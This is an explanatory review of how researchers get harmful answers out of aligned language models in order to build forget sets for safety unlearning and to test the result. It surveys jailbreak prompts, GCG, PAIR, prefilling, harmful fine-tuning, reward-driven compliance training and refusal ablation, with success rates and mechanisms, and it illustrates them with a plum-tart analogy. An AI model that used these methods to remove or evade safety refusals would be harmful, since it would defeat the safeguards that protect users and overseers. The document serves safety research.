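# Eliciting harmful answers from aligned language models to build and test safety unlearning

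## What safety unlearning is and why it needs harmful examples

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it loses chosen knowledge or behaviour and keeps the rest. It first drew interest because of privacy law, since a company asked to delete a person's data also has to deal with whatever a model learned from it. Safety unlearning applies the same technique to capabilities that could do harm, such as knowledge useful for building a biological weapon or a readiness to write instructions for a crime. In *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025) define the goal as a system that no longer shows what a corpus of examples demonstrates and performs as well as before on unrelated tasks. They consider privacy the easier case because a deletion request names particular records, whereas a capability has no clear boundary. A model that has lost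 one piece of chemistry knowledge may also reconstruct it from harmless knowledge it kept.

Large language models learn from enormous collections of text to continue a passage one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. An aligned model has been trained further to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual result as a refusal mechanism, in which the model identifies a request as harmful and declines it.

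Refusal leaves the underlying capability in place. *Exclusive Unlearning* (Sasaki, Nakayama and colleagues, 2026) tested several small aligned models on two sets of harmful questions, asked both plainly and inside jailbreak prompts, which are written or optimised to make an aligned model answer requests it would otherwise refuse. Meta's Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct gave unsafe answers to 7.0 and 8.8 per cent of the plain questions in the two sets, and to 52.5 and 51.1 per cent of the jailbroken ones. The larger OLMo-2-7B-Instruct gave unsafe answers to 0.0 and 0.9 per cent of the plain questions, and to 29.2 and 26.6 per cent of the jailbroken ones. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) presents unlearning as appealing because a jailbreak prompt cannot elicit knowledge the model no longer has.

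### The forget set and the retain set

Suppose a town outlaws plum tarts, and a developer must supply it with a model that cannot help anyone bake one. An aligned model only partly meets this requirement. It refuses when asked for a recipe, but it was trained on thousands of them, and a well-disguised request may still elicit one.

To make the model unlearn the plum tart, the developer needs two collections of text. The forget set contains what the model should lose, here plum tart recipes, or requests for them paired with full answers. The retain set contains what it should keep, such as apple pies, bread, the botany of the plum and ordinary conversation. Further training then pushes the model away from the forget set while keeping its behaviour on the retain set steady. In *From Theft to Bomb-Making* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024), each entry in the forget set has a harmful question,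 a harmful answer and a refusal. The refusal gives the model a proper way to handle the question, which it would still lack if it had only lost the answer. The retain set pairs harmless questions with helpful answers. Without it, the model might start refusing harmless requests too, which in the tart example could mean any request that mentions fruit.

These examples are the method's only source of information about its target. Li and colleagues warn that if the examples represent the target poorly, training deletes too little or too much.

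### Why the examples are hard to get

*Distinguishable Deletion* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) defines the forget set as a subset of the text on which the model was trained, but in practice hardly anyone can produce that subset. *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya, 2026) notes that training collections run to billions of items, too many to screen, and that retraining a large model without the offending ones can cost hundreds of millions of dollars. People outside the developing company usually cannot see the data at all. *Confess What You Know* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) adds that they therefore cannot see what the model memorised, so a forget set drawn up from outside may miss things the model knows and include things it never learned. That paper concerns private facts about individuals, but the difficulty does not depend on the facts being private.

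So researchers build a substitute. For scientific knowledge, they can use published literature. Li and colleagues gathered relevant papers from PubMed, the index of biomedical research, and passages on cybersecurity from GitHub, the code-hosting site, and used Wikipedia text as the retain set. Collecting such texts takes expert labour, and in *LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) call building forget sets a major bottleneck. They had GPT-4o-mini, an aligned model from OpenAI, write textbook-style chapters given only the name of a field, such as "biosecurity".

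An aligned model will write general prose about a sensitive field, but when asked plainly, it declines to give complete answers to the kinds of requests its safety training covers. A forget set aimed at such requests consists of exactly those answers. The tart town's model, for example, will explain pastry and stone fruit but refuse a request for the tart itself. That refusal can't serve as an example of what to forget, and a developer who put it in the forget set would be training the model to stop refusing.

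Elicitation is any procedure that makes a model show a capability it does not show when asked plainly. Some procedures change only the text the model receives. These include jailbreak prompts and prefilling, in which the researcher writes the first words of a compliant answer and lets the model continue. Other procedures change the model itself. Harmful fine-tuning trains an aligned model further on harmful requests with compliant answers, while refusal ablation removes the activations or weights that produce refusal and needs no harmful answers. A researcher may also question an uncensored model instead of the aligned one, using a published model whose refusals someone has already trained away. Zhang and colleagues had an uncensored relative of Llama 3 answer 100 harmful requests, checked every answer by hand and regenerated the unsatisfactory ones.

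Unlearning may not need harmful examples at all. Sasaki and colleagues argue that nobody can list every harmful answer in advance, so they use no forget set. They specify only what the model should keep, sample text from the model itself, and train it towards random output on everything else. When medicine was the field to keep, every model they treated gave unsafe answers to at most 0.3 per cent of jailbroken questions. But the models also lost their harmless abilities outside medicine, and Sasaki and colleagues consider the method less suited to general-purpose models. A hospital might accept that loss, but developers of a general assistant still need harmful examples to specify what the model should lose.

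The elicitation techniques used to build the forget set before training are also used afterwards to test the result. Asking the model directly is not enough, because a model that has lost harmful information and one that is withholding it may give the same reply. Barez and colleagues call for adversarial evaluation for this reason. They cite studies in which reworded inputs drew out supposedly unlearned knowledge, and others in which fine-tuning on a few examples brought it back, a procedure known as a relearning test. Diamant and colleagues hold that if any method can recover the information, the model had only suppressed it.

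### Knowledge and compliance

The town could worry that the model has hazardous knowledge about plum tarts, such as whether the pastry goes into the oven before the fruit. Multiple-choice questions can test for this. The town could also worry about harmful compliance, meaning that the model would write a recipe a person could follow if someone requested one. Testing for that means making the request and reading the response.

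A model can be capable of answering a request without being willing to, or willing without being capable. An aligned model has the knowledge but refuses to use it. A model that has lost its refusals but never learned to bake will readily give a tart recipe, but the recipe won't work. In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) distinguish willingness from capability and point out that a useful answer takes both. Li and colleagues add that a model that scores low on a test of hazardous facts probably lacks what a weapon-maker would need, but a high score does not mean the model is dangerous, because it may be unable to combine the facts into a working sequence of steps.

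Much of the literature uses the phrase "harmful knowledge" for both. Zhang and colleagues explicitly use it for everything that goes into a harmful response, and their examples are a racist joke and the steps for making a bomb. Making a bomb requires particular facts, but a racist joke requires hardly any, and it is difficult to say what a model would have to forget to be unable to write one. Their results reflect this difficulty to some extent. The attacks that still succeeded after unlearning often involved open-ended requests, such as one for a post calling disabled people an economic burden, where the relevant material is scattered across much of what the model knows.

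*Faithful Dual-constrained Erasure for Robust LLM Safety Alignment* (2026) reports factual forgetting separately from "safe output control", which means preventing harmful answers. One of its measures of safe output control is the share of outputs that contain refusal words. A rise in that share is good evidence about compliance but almost none about knowledge, since a model can refuse to state a fact it still holds.

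### The question sets

Papers on this subject often use the same three collections of questions. AdvBench, which Andy Zou and colleagues published in 2023, contains 520 harmful requests written by a language model and tests whether a model complies with them. The requests are repetitive. Souly and colleagues counted 24 for bomb-making instructions, about 5 per cent of the set. Some researchers therefore use only a 50-request subset without the near-duplicates.

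HarmBench also tests compliance, with more varied requests. Mazeika and colleagues wrote 510 harmful behaviours that a model should not carry out, choosing ones that break laws or widely held norms. Of these, 200 are standard self-contained requests, 100 ask for copyrighted text, 100 come with a passage of context and 110 come with an image. Unlearning studies mostly use the standard requests. Zhang and colleagues, for example, trained on 100 of them and kept the other 100 for testing.

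WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, tests knowledge with four-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry, which specialists wrote at a cost of more than $200,000. Li and colleagues report 4,157 questions, but Yang and colleagues count roughly 1,270 in biology, 1,990 in cybersecurity and 408 in chemistry, or about 3,670 in total, so studies that cite WMDP may not all have used the same set. The specialists deliberately left out the most dangerous material and covered its precursors, neighbours and components instead. To test whether the proxy works, Li and colleagues kept back 122 biology questions that they judged too sensitive to publish. Models scored about the same on these as on the public ones, both before and after unlearning.

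Random guessing among four options gives an average score of 25 per cent, so a model with no relevant knowledge should score about that. Zephyr-7B, an open model that Li and colleagues tested, scored 65.5 per cent on the biology questions. If it answered a share *k* of the questions from knowledge and guessed evenly on the rest, then *k* + (1 − *k*)/4 = 0.655, so *k* is 54 per cent. After unlearning it scored 29.3 per cent, which on the same assumption puts *k* at about 6 per cent. The scoring procedure counts whichever of the letters A to D the model rates most probable as its answer, so the model cannot refuse. This makes WMDP a fairly clean test of knowledge, though Li and colleagues acknowledge that a model may retain knowledge that its letter scores don't measure.

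### The measures

For compliance the usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that get an answer judged harmful:

attack success rate = requests with an answer judged harmful ÷ requests tested

An attack's measured success rate depends largely on how success is judged. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) ran eight attacks on three open models, using the 50-request subset of AdvBench. One attack translated each request into languages rare in training data. This attack succeeded in 96.0 per cent of cases when any answer without a stock refusal phrase counted as a success, but in 2.7 per cent when a language model graded the same answers for usable content. On one of the three models, 31 of the 50 answers they reviewed only translated the request back into English.

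The number of attempts also matters, because many studies count a request as a success if any one of several answers passes. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the probability of at least one success in *K* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*. An attack that works one time in a hundred therefore reaches about 60 per cent over 90 attempts, even though the attack itself is no better. Nguyen and colleagues also put each request to Llama 2 a hundred times without a jailbreak. The success rate was 100 per cent when judged by refusal phrases and 50 per cent when judged by the stricter grader. Attack success rates are comparable only when the judge and the number of attempts are the same.

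The StrongREJECT score is the stricter kind of measure. Souly and colleagues have a language model decide whether an answer refuses, and rate from 1 to 5 how specific and how convincing it is. They rescale both ratings to run from 0 to 1, and then

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) ÷ 2

where "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. A tart recipe rated 4 for specificity and 5 for conviction gets (0.75 + 1) ÷ 2 = 0.875. An apology gets 0, and so does cheerful nonsense about pastry. Against human ratings of 1,361 answers, Souly and colleagues found that matching refusal phrases overstated harm by 0.484 on average, on a scale that ends at 1, while their own score was off by 0.012. That accuracy belongs to the grading model they used. Nguyen and colleagues applied the same instructions with a different one, and say themselves that the original accuracy checks do not carry over.

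Perplexity measures something else: how improbable the model finds a harmful answer that somebody else has written. For an answer of *T* tokens,

perplexity = exp( −(1/*T*) × Σ log *p*ₜ )

where *p*ₜ is the probability that the model gives to token *t*, given the question and the tokens before it. Take a four-token scrap of tart recipe to whose tokens the model gives probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 1. Their product is 1/16, the fourth root of 16 is 2, and so the perplexity is 2, as if the model were choosing between two equally likely tokens at every step. If unlearning lowers the probabilities to 0.01, 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1, perplexity rises to 100.

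Zhang and colleagues report a perplexity of 1.80 on harmful answers for a version of Llama 3.1 without added safety training. Training it to refuse raised the figure only to 1.82, while three unlearning methods raised it to between 31,500 and 1.95 million. Refusal training has so little effect partly because a refusal depends mostly on the first few words, while perplexity averages over all of them. In a 200-token answer, cutting the first token's probability from near certainty to one in a million raises perplexity by about 7 per cent. Low perplexity therefore shows that a model would continue a harmful answer fluently once someone had started it. High perplexity is weaker evidence, because it concerns one particular wording. Yang and colleagues object that making given sequences of tokens less likely is not the same as removing the knowledge behind them. A model could assign a very low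 probability to the original answer and still give the same information in other words.

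## Getting harmful answers by changing the prompt

Jailbreak prompts change an aligned model's input but not its weights, the numbers adjusted during training. People write these prompts by hand or generate them with an optimisation program or a second language model. Often they only need to send text and read the reply, which NIST (2025), the US standards agency, calls query access, but some methods require access to the weights.

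### What each kind of prompt alters

Some hand-written prompts frame the harmful request with other instructions. NIST's examples include asking the model to open agreeably, forbidding the usual wording of refusals, demanding an unusual style, and role-play, in which the model answers as a character. Others disguise the request by encoding it, replacing its sensitive words or translating it into a less common language. All of these methods require only query access to the model, and an attacker or tester can often reuse the same framing for many different requests.

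Optimised prompts come from a search. The best-known method, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), attaches a string of tokens to the request and keeps altering the string to reduce

loss = −log *p*(target | request and added string)

where the target is usually an affirmative opening to the answer. The search relies on gradients, which estimate how the loss would respond to each possible change, and only someone who holds the weights can compute them. It is also slow. Mazeika and colleagues needed about 20 minutes on a data-centre processor to produce one prompt for a model of 7 billion parameters, so a hundred questions would take some 33 hours. AutoDAN pursues the same target with a genetic algorithm, which breeds variants of a prompt and keeps the text readable. According to NIST, some optimised prompts found on an open model also work on closed ones.

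An attacker model can do the rewriting instead. *The Jailbreak Tax* (Nikolić, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes PAIR, in which an attacker model rewords the request, the target model replies, and a third model judges the reply. The cycle repeats until the judge reports success. The attacker model uses devices such as fiction, role-play and emotional appeals. PAIR needs only query access, but the rewording can change the question. Nikolić and colleagues instructed their attacker model to alter only the surrounding context, so that it wouldn't drop information needed for the answer.

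Many-shot prompts place many sample dialogues before the request, each showing an assistant answering a forbidden question. Nikolić and colleagues used 50, 100 and 200 dialogues. The method needs a supply of such answers to start with, which is a drawback for a researcher trying to collect them. Multi-turn methods spread the attempt over a conversation. Crescendo, which NIST gives as an example, starts with seemingly harmless messages and adapts each new one to the model's last reply.

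Prefilling doesn't change the request, but it requires control over the text that the model continues, which anyone running an open model has. Some commercial services have also allowed it. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) cites an interface that Anthropic offered at the time for its Claude models.

### Why the prompts work

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposed two ways in which safety training fails, and most later papers start from this explanation. The first is competing objectives, in which a prompt sets a model's training to continue text plausibly and follow instructions against its training to refuse. For example, a prompt can ask the model to begin with an agreeable opening. The model complies because the request looks harmless, and a refusal would then be an unlikely continuation. When Wei and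 colleagues tested this by replacing the agreeable opening with a neutral greeting, or by reversing the instructions that discouraged refusal, GPT-4 stopped giving the harmful answers.

The second is mismatched generalisation. A model learns from far more varied text in its original training than in its safety training, so it can understand requests in forms that its safety training never covered. Encoded requests are the clearest case. Multi-turn conversation may be another, since *Speak Out of Turn*, a 2024 paper, notes that multi-turn dialogue was uncommon in safety training.

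With attacks built on these two ideas, Wei and colleagues got GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, both long superseded, to give on-topic answers to more than 96 per cent of their test prompts, including all 32 that they took or adapted from the developers' own safety testing. They also predicted that larger models would not solve the problem and might make mismatched generalisation worse, because larger models understand more ways of disguising a request. The evidence on size is mixed. Mazeika and colleagues found no correlation between size and robustness within model families. In line with the prediction, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *HARC* that an attack which hides requests in computer code succeeded on 35.0 per cent of requests to Llama-3.1-8B and 68.8 per cent of requests to the 70-billion-parameter version.

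In 2024 Qi and colleagues proposed a more specific explanation, which they called shallow safety alignment, in which safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of an answer. They compared aligned models with their unaligned base models on 330 harmful instructions. Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1 per cent of its answers with one of two stock refusals. Its base model gave harmful answers to 68.6 per cent of the instructions, but to only 2.1 per cent when Qi and colleagues started its answers with a refusal. Safety training therefore only had to make the model begin with a refusal, which the base model could already continue.

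They then measured where the two models differ, with the Kullback–Leibler divergence at each position in a harmful answer:

D = Σ *p*(aligned) × log( *p*(aligned) ÷ *p*(base) )

The sum runs over every possible next token. Suppose that, for a plum tart request, the base model starts a refusal with probability 0.05 and a recipe with probability 0.95, while the aligned model's probabilities are 0.99 and 0.01. The divergence is then about 2.9. A few words into a recipe, the choice may be between "butter" and "flour", with probabilities of 0.62 and 0.38 in the base model and 0.60 and 0.40 in the aligned one. The divergence is now less than 0.001, so the two models behave almost identically once the recipe is under way. Qi and colleagues found this pattern in both Llama and Gemma models. As they supplied more tokens of a harmful answer, the aligned models' rate of harmful continuations rose from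 near zero to over 50 per cent.

This explanation fits prefilling well, and also GCG, which usually tries to make the model produce the same kind of opening that prefilling inserts directly. It fits disguised requests less well, since the model may never detect anything to refuse.

### What research since 2025 has added

*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) derives the shallowness of alignment from a model's tendency to continue whatever it has begun. Once a refusal has started, its later words are probable, so training has little to correct there and most of the learning falls on the opening. *ShallowDefend* (2026) still takes shallow alignment as a working assumption, and builds a defence that moves the decision to refuse from the opening phrase to an explicit assessment of the request.

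Other researchers average a model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) over harmful requests, subtract the average over harmless ones, and treat the difference as a direction. They use how far a new request lies along that direction as a signal. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found one direction for harmfulness and another for refusal. To tell the two apart, they asked models whether a request could cause harm. Shifting a harmless request's activations along the harmfulness direction changed the reply to yes, while shifting them along the refusal direction generally did not, though it made the models refuse ordinary requests.

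Jailbreak prompts affect the refusal and harmfulness signals differently. Zhao and colleagues found that optimised strings and ready-made templates generally lowered the refusal signal, sometimes while the harmfulness signal stayed high. Persuasive rewording sometimes lowered the harmfulness signal. Chua and colleagues saw a similar split in Llama-3.1-8B, where a persona framing suppressed only the refusal signal and code obfuscation suppressed both. PAIR suppressed the harmfulness signal while the refusal signal stayed active, yet the model complied. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the refusal signal alone determines whether a model refuses.

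With the persona framing and PAIR, both signals were strong again while the model wrote its answer, but too late to make it refuse. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) likewise reports that harmful answers become easier to detect from a model's activations as they get longer. Prefilling leaves the request undisguised and adds words after it, so the harm signal at the end of the request cannot change. In *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026), prefilling still cut a small model's refusal rate from 100 to 3 per cent.

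These explanations do not form a complete theory. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) says the reasons for particular failures are not well enough understood. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, cautions that locating refusal in certain components of a model does not show that safety as a whole is an added filter. *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (2026) varied persona, scenario and closing instruction separately and found that their effects depended on context. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) tests whether techniques that a model resists individually succeed when combined, as mismatched generalisation would predict.

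### How much each method yields

Zhang and colleagues ran several of these methods on the same models, before any unlearning, with the two sets of 100 HarmBench questions that they used for training and testing. The table gives the percentage of answers judged harmful.

| Method | Access needed | Llama-3.1-8B, training questions | Llama-3.1-8B, test questions | Mistral-7B, training questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
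| Plain request | queries | 20.0 | 25.0 | 63.0 |
| Hand-written prompts | queries | 65.4 | 67.8 | 73.2 |
| GCG | weights | 55.0 | 73.0 | 83.0 |
| PAIR | queries | 67.0 | 80.0 | 74.0 |
| AutoDAN | token probabilities | 85.0 | 91.0 | 95.0 |
| Prefilling | control of the answer's start | 91.0 | 87.0 | 96.0 |

Prefilling takes the least effort of the methods that go beyond a typed message, and it gives the highest yield in two of the three columns. The shallow-alignment account would predict this, and another result from Zhang and colleagues supports that account. When they trained Llama to refuse the same 100 questions, success on plain requests fell from 20 to 16 per cent, but success with prefilling rose from 91 to 93 per cent.

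The rest of the ranking is less certain. With 100 questions, chance can move a figure by nearly ten points either way, and GCG's results on the two question sets differ by 18 points, although the questions were split at random. The figure for hand-written prompts is an average over ten prompts, so trying all ten on each question would probably get harmful answers to more questions.

The starting models also differed slightly from the published ones. Zhang and colleagues had fine-tuned them on 1,000 ordinary dialogues to make the comparison with their unlearned models fair, and they acknowledge that this may have weakened the refusals. Chua and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B without that step and report 47.0 per cent for PAIR, compared with Zhang and colleagues' 67. A lower figure is expected if the fine-tuning weakened refusals, but Chua and colleagues also used different questions and a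 different judge, so we can't tell how much of the gap came from the fine-tuning.

Zhang and colleagues judged the answers with the HarmBench classifier, which counts any clear attempt at the harmful task as a success, even a program that doesn't run. Mazeika and colleagues chose that standard to measure a model's willingness separately from its competence. For a forget set, 91 per cent is therefore the share of questions that produced a candidate answer, and somebody still has to check whether those answers are usable.

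### What this means for collecting answers

Prompting leaves the weights unchanged, so the answers come from the same model that is to unlearn them. Methods that train the model further might teach it something new or damage what it knew. A researcher can also ask the same question on its own and with several different prompts, then compare the answers. This requires only query access, so it works even when the developer keeps the weights private. However, the prompt also shapes the answers, which matters when they are used in a forget set.

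A prompt works better on some questions than others, so the questions that get answers may not represent the questions asked. Suppose the tart town's developer has 100 questions about baking plum tarts and 100 about buying plums illegally, and a prompt gets answers to 90 of the baking questions and 30 of the buying questions. Three-quarters of the resulting forget set is about baking, although the questions were evenly split. Mazeika and colleagues found fairly similar success rates across topics when they averaged over many models, but substantial differences from one model to another. A developer collects answers from one model, so the average may not apply.

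The kind of prompt could also matter. Zhao and colleagues found that the harmfulness direction varies between categories of risk, while the refusal direction is much the same for all of them. Prompts that suppress refusal might therefore work more evenly across topics than prompts that disguise harm, though confirming this would take a topic-by-topic comparison. Using several methods and setting a quota for each topic would reduce the bias, but some would remain if no method elicits answers to certain questions. Those may be the questions that safety training covered most thoroughly because the harm is greatest. Testing the unlearned model with the same prompts wouldn't reveal this gap, because they never elicited answers to those questions.

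Prompts also affect the wording of the answers. A model told to open in a certain way, adopt a character or reply in code will often do so throughout, and a prefilled answer contains the researcher's own words. Zhang and colleagues observe that very different jailbreak prompts lead to similar harmful answers, which suggests that the core of an answer stays much the same under different framings. But their unlearning also removed wording around that core. In one answer to a training question, the probability of a token in a stock phrase that introduces a list of steps fell from 0.354 to about 2 in 100 billion. The probability of a similar opening word in a harmless answer barely changed, from 0.934 to 0.928, so the model had lost the phrase mainly in harmful contexts.

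Training that suppresses an ordinary opening will presumably suppress a character's catchphrase too. If every answer in the forget set begins with the same catchphrase, the model can make all of those answers improbable just by avoiding it, and may still give the harmful information without the persona. Researchers can easily cut prefilled words because they know exactly which words they added, but a persona or fictional setting can run through every sentence, so removing it means rewriting the answer. Some prompts also alter the substance of the answers. Nikolić and colleagues found that certain methods make answers much less accurate.

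## Getting harmful answers by changing the model

A researcher who removes a model's refusals can ask each question plainly and get an answer with no persona, code or prefilled opening to strip out. There are four ways to get such a model. Harmful fine-tuning and reinforcement learning train the aligned model further, refusal ablation edits its internal signals directly, and borrowing an uncensored model replaces it with one that someone else has altered. Training and editing require either the weights or a service that trains models for its customers. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that safeguards are much easier to remove from open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify.

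### Harmful fine-tuning

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a small, specialised set of examples. If the examples pair harmful requests with compliant answers, fine-tuning lowers the model's perplexity on such answers. Many unlearning methods are designed to raise this perplexity.

In 2023 Xiangyu Qi, Yi Zeng and colleagues reported that fine-tuning an aligned model on a few harmful examples could undo its safety training, and that fine-tuning on harmless examples alone could unintentionally weaken it. Several other groups found at about the same time that a small amount of fine-tuning was enough to undo safety training.

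*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) gives a more recent measurement, using five versions of Llama 3 8B. One was Meta's ordinary aligned model. The researchers made the other four by ablating refusals and then using probes as a training signal to restore safety. Probes are small classifiers that detect signs of harmfulness in a model's activations. The researchers fine-tuned each version on 400 conversations, varying the share that were harmful, and then asked it 40 harmful questions. The table gives the StrongREJECT scores of the ordinary model and one of the probe-trained versions.

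| Harmful share of the 400 conversations | Ordinary aligned model | A probe-trained version |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| 0% | 0.12 | 0.83 |
| 20% | 0.86 | 0.66 |
| 40% | 0.83 | 0.70 |
| 60% | 0.84 | 0.72 |
| 80% | 0.83 | 0.76 |
| 100% | 0.82 | 0.75 |

When at least 20 per cent of the training conversations were harmful, all five versions scored between 0.66 and 0.87. Twenty per cent was 80 conversations, but the harmful answers were short and made up only 7 per cent of the training text. Adding more harmful conversations did not raise the ordinary model's score. The researchers tested no share between 0 and 20 per cent, so the minimum needed could be well below 80 conversations.

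Fine-tuning on harmless conversations alone removed the safety of all four probe-trained versions but left the ordinary model almost unchanged. The researchers suggest, but did not test, that the probe training was a small update to a model without refusals, and that any further training overrode this update. The 2023 warning about harmless data therefore holds for some models but not others. Anyone collecting a forget set can't rely on harmless fine-tuning, which would be attractive because it could elicit harmful answers without teaching any.

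The probe-trained version in the table also scored higher after harmless training (0.83) than after training with 20 per cent harmful conversations (0.66), possibly because the harmful examples were worse than what the model could write itself. StrongREJECT gives specific answers higher scores, so a model that learns to imitate short, vague ones will lose points even though it complies.

### Rewarding compliance

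Reinforcement learning needs no written answers to imitate. The model writes several answers to each request, a scoring program rates them, and training makes the better-rated ones more likely. A common version compares each answer with the others in its group:

advantage = (reward − group's mean reward) ÷ group's standard deviation

Suppose the tart town's model answers a recipe request four times, with three refusals and one recipe, and the scorer gives a recipe 1 and a refusal 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so the recipe has an advantage of about 1.7 and each refusal about −0.6. Training then makes recipes more likely. If the model had refused all four times, every reward would equal the mean and the model would learn nothing from that request. Reinforcement learning therefore works only if the model already complies at least occasionally.

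In *Bait*, Huang, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) tried this through a commercial service where customers supply the requests and the scoring program, and the provider trains the model. Training with a scoring program that preferred harmful answers raised the harm score of OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20b, as rated by another model, from 0.2 to 67.7 on AdvBench and from 0.3 to 79.2 on HarmBench. The score rose less, from 5.3 to 53.0, on a third set of questions from the same collection as the training requests. They say such an attack can cost as little as $20.

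They also found that the model's written reasoning had changed from planning a refusal to planning a reply, even though the scorer had seen only final answers. The model now also complied with a request about a type of software attack that they could not find in the training data. This is only one example, but it suggests that the training taught a general tendency to answer, while the content of the answer came from earlier training.

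In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) used the same method at OpenAI on the larger gpt-oss-120b. Rewarding compliance with unsafe requests reduced refusals to nearly 0 per cent, and the model kept its scores on general benchmarks such as GPQA, a set of hard science questions.

### Refusal ablation

The harmfulness and refusal directions described earlier were ways to study a model. Refusal ablation uses a refusal direction to change it. If *h* is the list of numbers that makes up an activation and *r* is the refusal direction, scaled to length 1, the edited activation is

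*h*′ = *h* − (*h* · *r*) *r*

The product *h* · *r* measures how much refusal the activation contains, and the subtraction removes exactly that much. For an activation of two numbers, (3, 4), and a refusal direction of (0, 1), the result is (3, 0). Real activations have thousands of numbers, and the refusal direction usually involves many of them, so the subtraction also removes anything else the model represents along that direction. Researchers can make the subtraction each time the model runs, or change the weights so that the model can no longer add anything in that direction to its activations.

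The procedure uses no harmful answers, so it can't teach the model a harmful fact. This is its main advantage for building a forget set.

How well ablation works varies a great deal. *Alignment via Training Against Probes* found that it raised the StrongREJECT score of the ordinary Llama 3 8B Instruct from 0.09 to 0.76 on the same 40 questions. *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods* (Young, 2025) compared four ablation programs on models from several developers. The table shows results on eight of those models for one program, which automatically searches for an edit that removes refusals while disturbing the model little. The last column gives the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the edited and original models at the first token of replies to harmless requests.

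| Model | Refusals left per 100 harmful requests | Divergence on harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B-beta | 2 | 0.076 |
| DeepSeek-7B-chat | 16 | 0.043 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 16 | 0.317 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24 | 0.056 |
| Qwen3-8B | 25 | 0.210 |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 25 | 0.248 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 42 | 1.646 |
| StableLM-2-12B | 54 | 1.605 |

Models that kept more refusals also tended to change more on harmless requests (correlation 0.87), so they did not keep refusing simply because the program left them unchanged. Zephyr's result is weak evidence about ablation, because its developers gave it no dedicated safety training and it may have rarely refused even before ablation.

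The counts probably overstate how many refusals remained. Young identified refusals by stock phrases such as "sorry" or "illegal", but ablated models often include a disclaimer and then answer anyway. On 900 answers to another set of questions, phrase matching classed 72.2 per cent as non-refusals, while a trained classifier classed 95.7 per cent that way. Phrase matching overstated the success of jailbreaks, but here it understates how well ablation removes refusals. Neither method measures the quality of the answers.

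The edits sometimes damaged other abilities. Young tested three of the models on GSM8K, a set of school-level mathematics problems. The searching program cut Yi-1.5-9B's score from 70.9 to 52.1 per cent, whereas two simpler programs left it at 72.4 and 70.5. Mistral's score hardly changed under any of them. The divergence in the table did not predict the damage. DeepSeek had the lowest divergence but lost 4.5 points on GSM8K, while Mistral had a higher one and lost 0.2. A model's first token can stay the same while the reasoning after it goes wrong. Young ran each edit only once, so some of the difference between programs may be luck, though the gap of about 20 points on Yi is far larger than the benchmark's sampling error.

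How well a model's refusals survive ablation depends on its training as well as its model family. In *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration*, Agnihotri, Jakubassa and colleagues (2025) tested six variants of a small model, SmolLM2-1.7B, whose developers had added safety measures during the original training. The measures included filtering out unsafe text, rewriting unsafe passages as educational ones, tagging harmful text, and adding dialogues with refusals. The researchers gave 50 harmful and 50 harmless requests to each variant and to four other models, before and after ablation. A variant with only filtering and rewriting refused the largest number of harmful requests before ablation, but lost many of those refusals after it. The variant that combined all the measures changed the least of the six and still refused most harmful requests. GPT-5 judged the answers.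 On a sample of 200, its judgements correlated at 0.98 with those of two human raters, who agreed with each other on 195.

Agnihotri and colleagues suggest that several measures spread safety over many features, so no single direction carries it. The probe-trained versions of Llama fit that idea. They seldom refuse outright, and tend instead to treat a harmful request as harmless or to produce broken text. In the versions whose probes the researchers had kept updating, ablation changed the scores by at most 0.07, but fine-tuning on harmless data completely undid their safety.

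An ablation can also fail because of the edit used. Agnihotri and colleagues applied one simple edit to every model and found that Qwen3 lost no refusals. Young's program tried 50 candidate edits for each model and left Qwen3-8B with 25 refusals per 100 prompts. Removing refusals is also less useful for building a forget set if filtering kept harmful material out of the model's original training data. The model will comply but have little harmful information to give, and counting refusals won't reveal this.

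### Does training reveal knowledge or add it?

A forget set should contain information the aligned model had before anyone altered it. Suppose the tart town's developer fine-tunes the model on 80 recipes, all with a layer of almond cream under the plums, and the model then recommends almond cream. The recommendation may come from the model's original training or from the 80 recipes. If it comes from the recipes, a forget set made from the model's answers would target information the original model never had.

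Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) point out in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* that it isn't always clear whether fine-tuning that undoes safety training elicits a hidden capability or teaches it again. They say that a model has a capability if some reasonable prompt elicits it, meaning a prompt that doesn't effectively supply the capability itself. For example, a reasonable prompt could ask the model to translate French like a professional, but couldn't include a French–English dictionary. Fine-tuning data can also supply the capability being tested.

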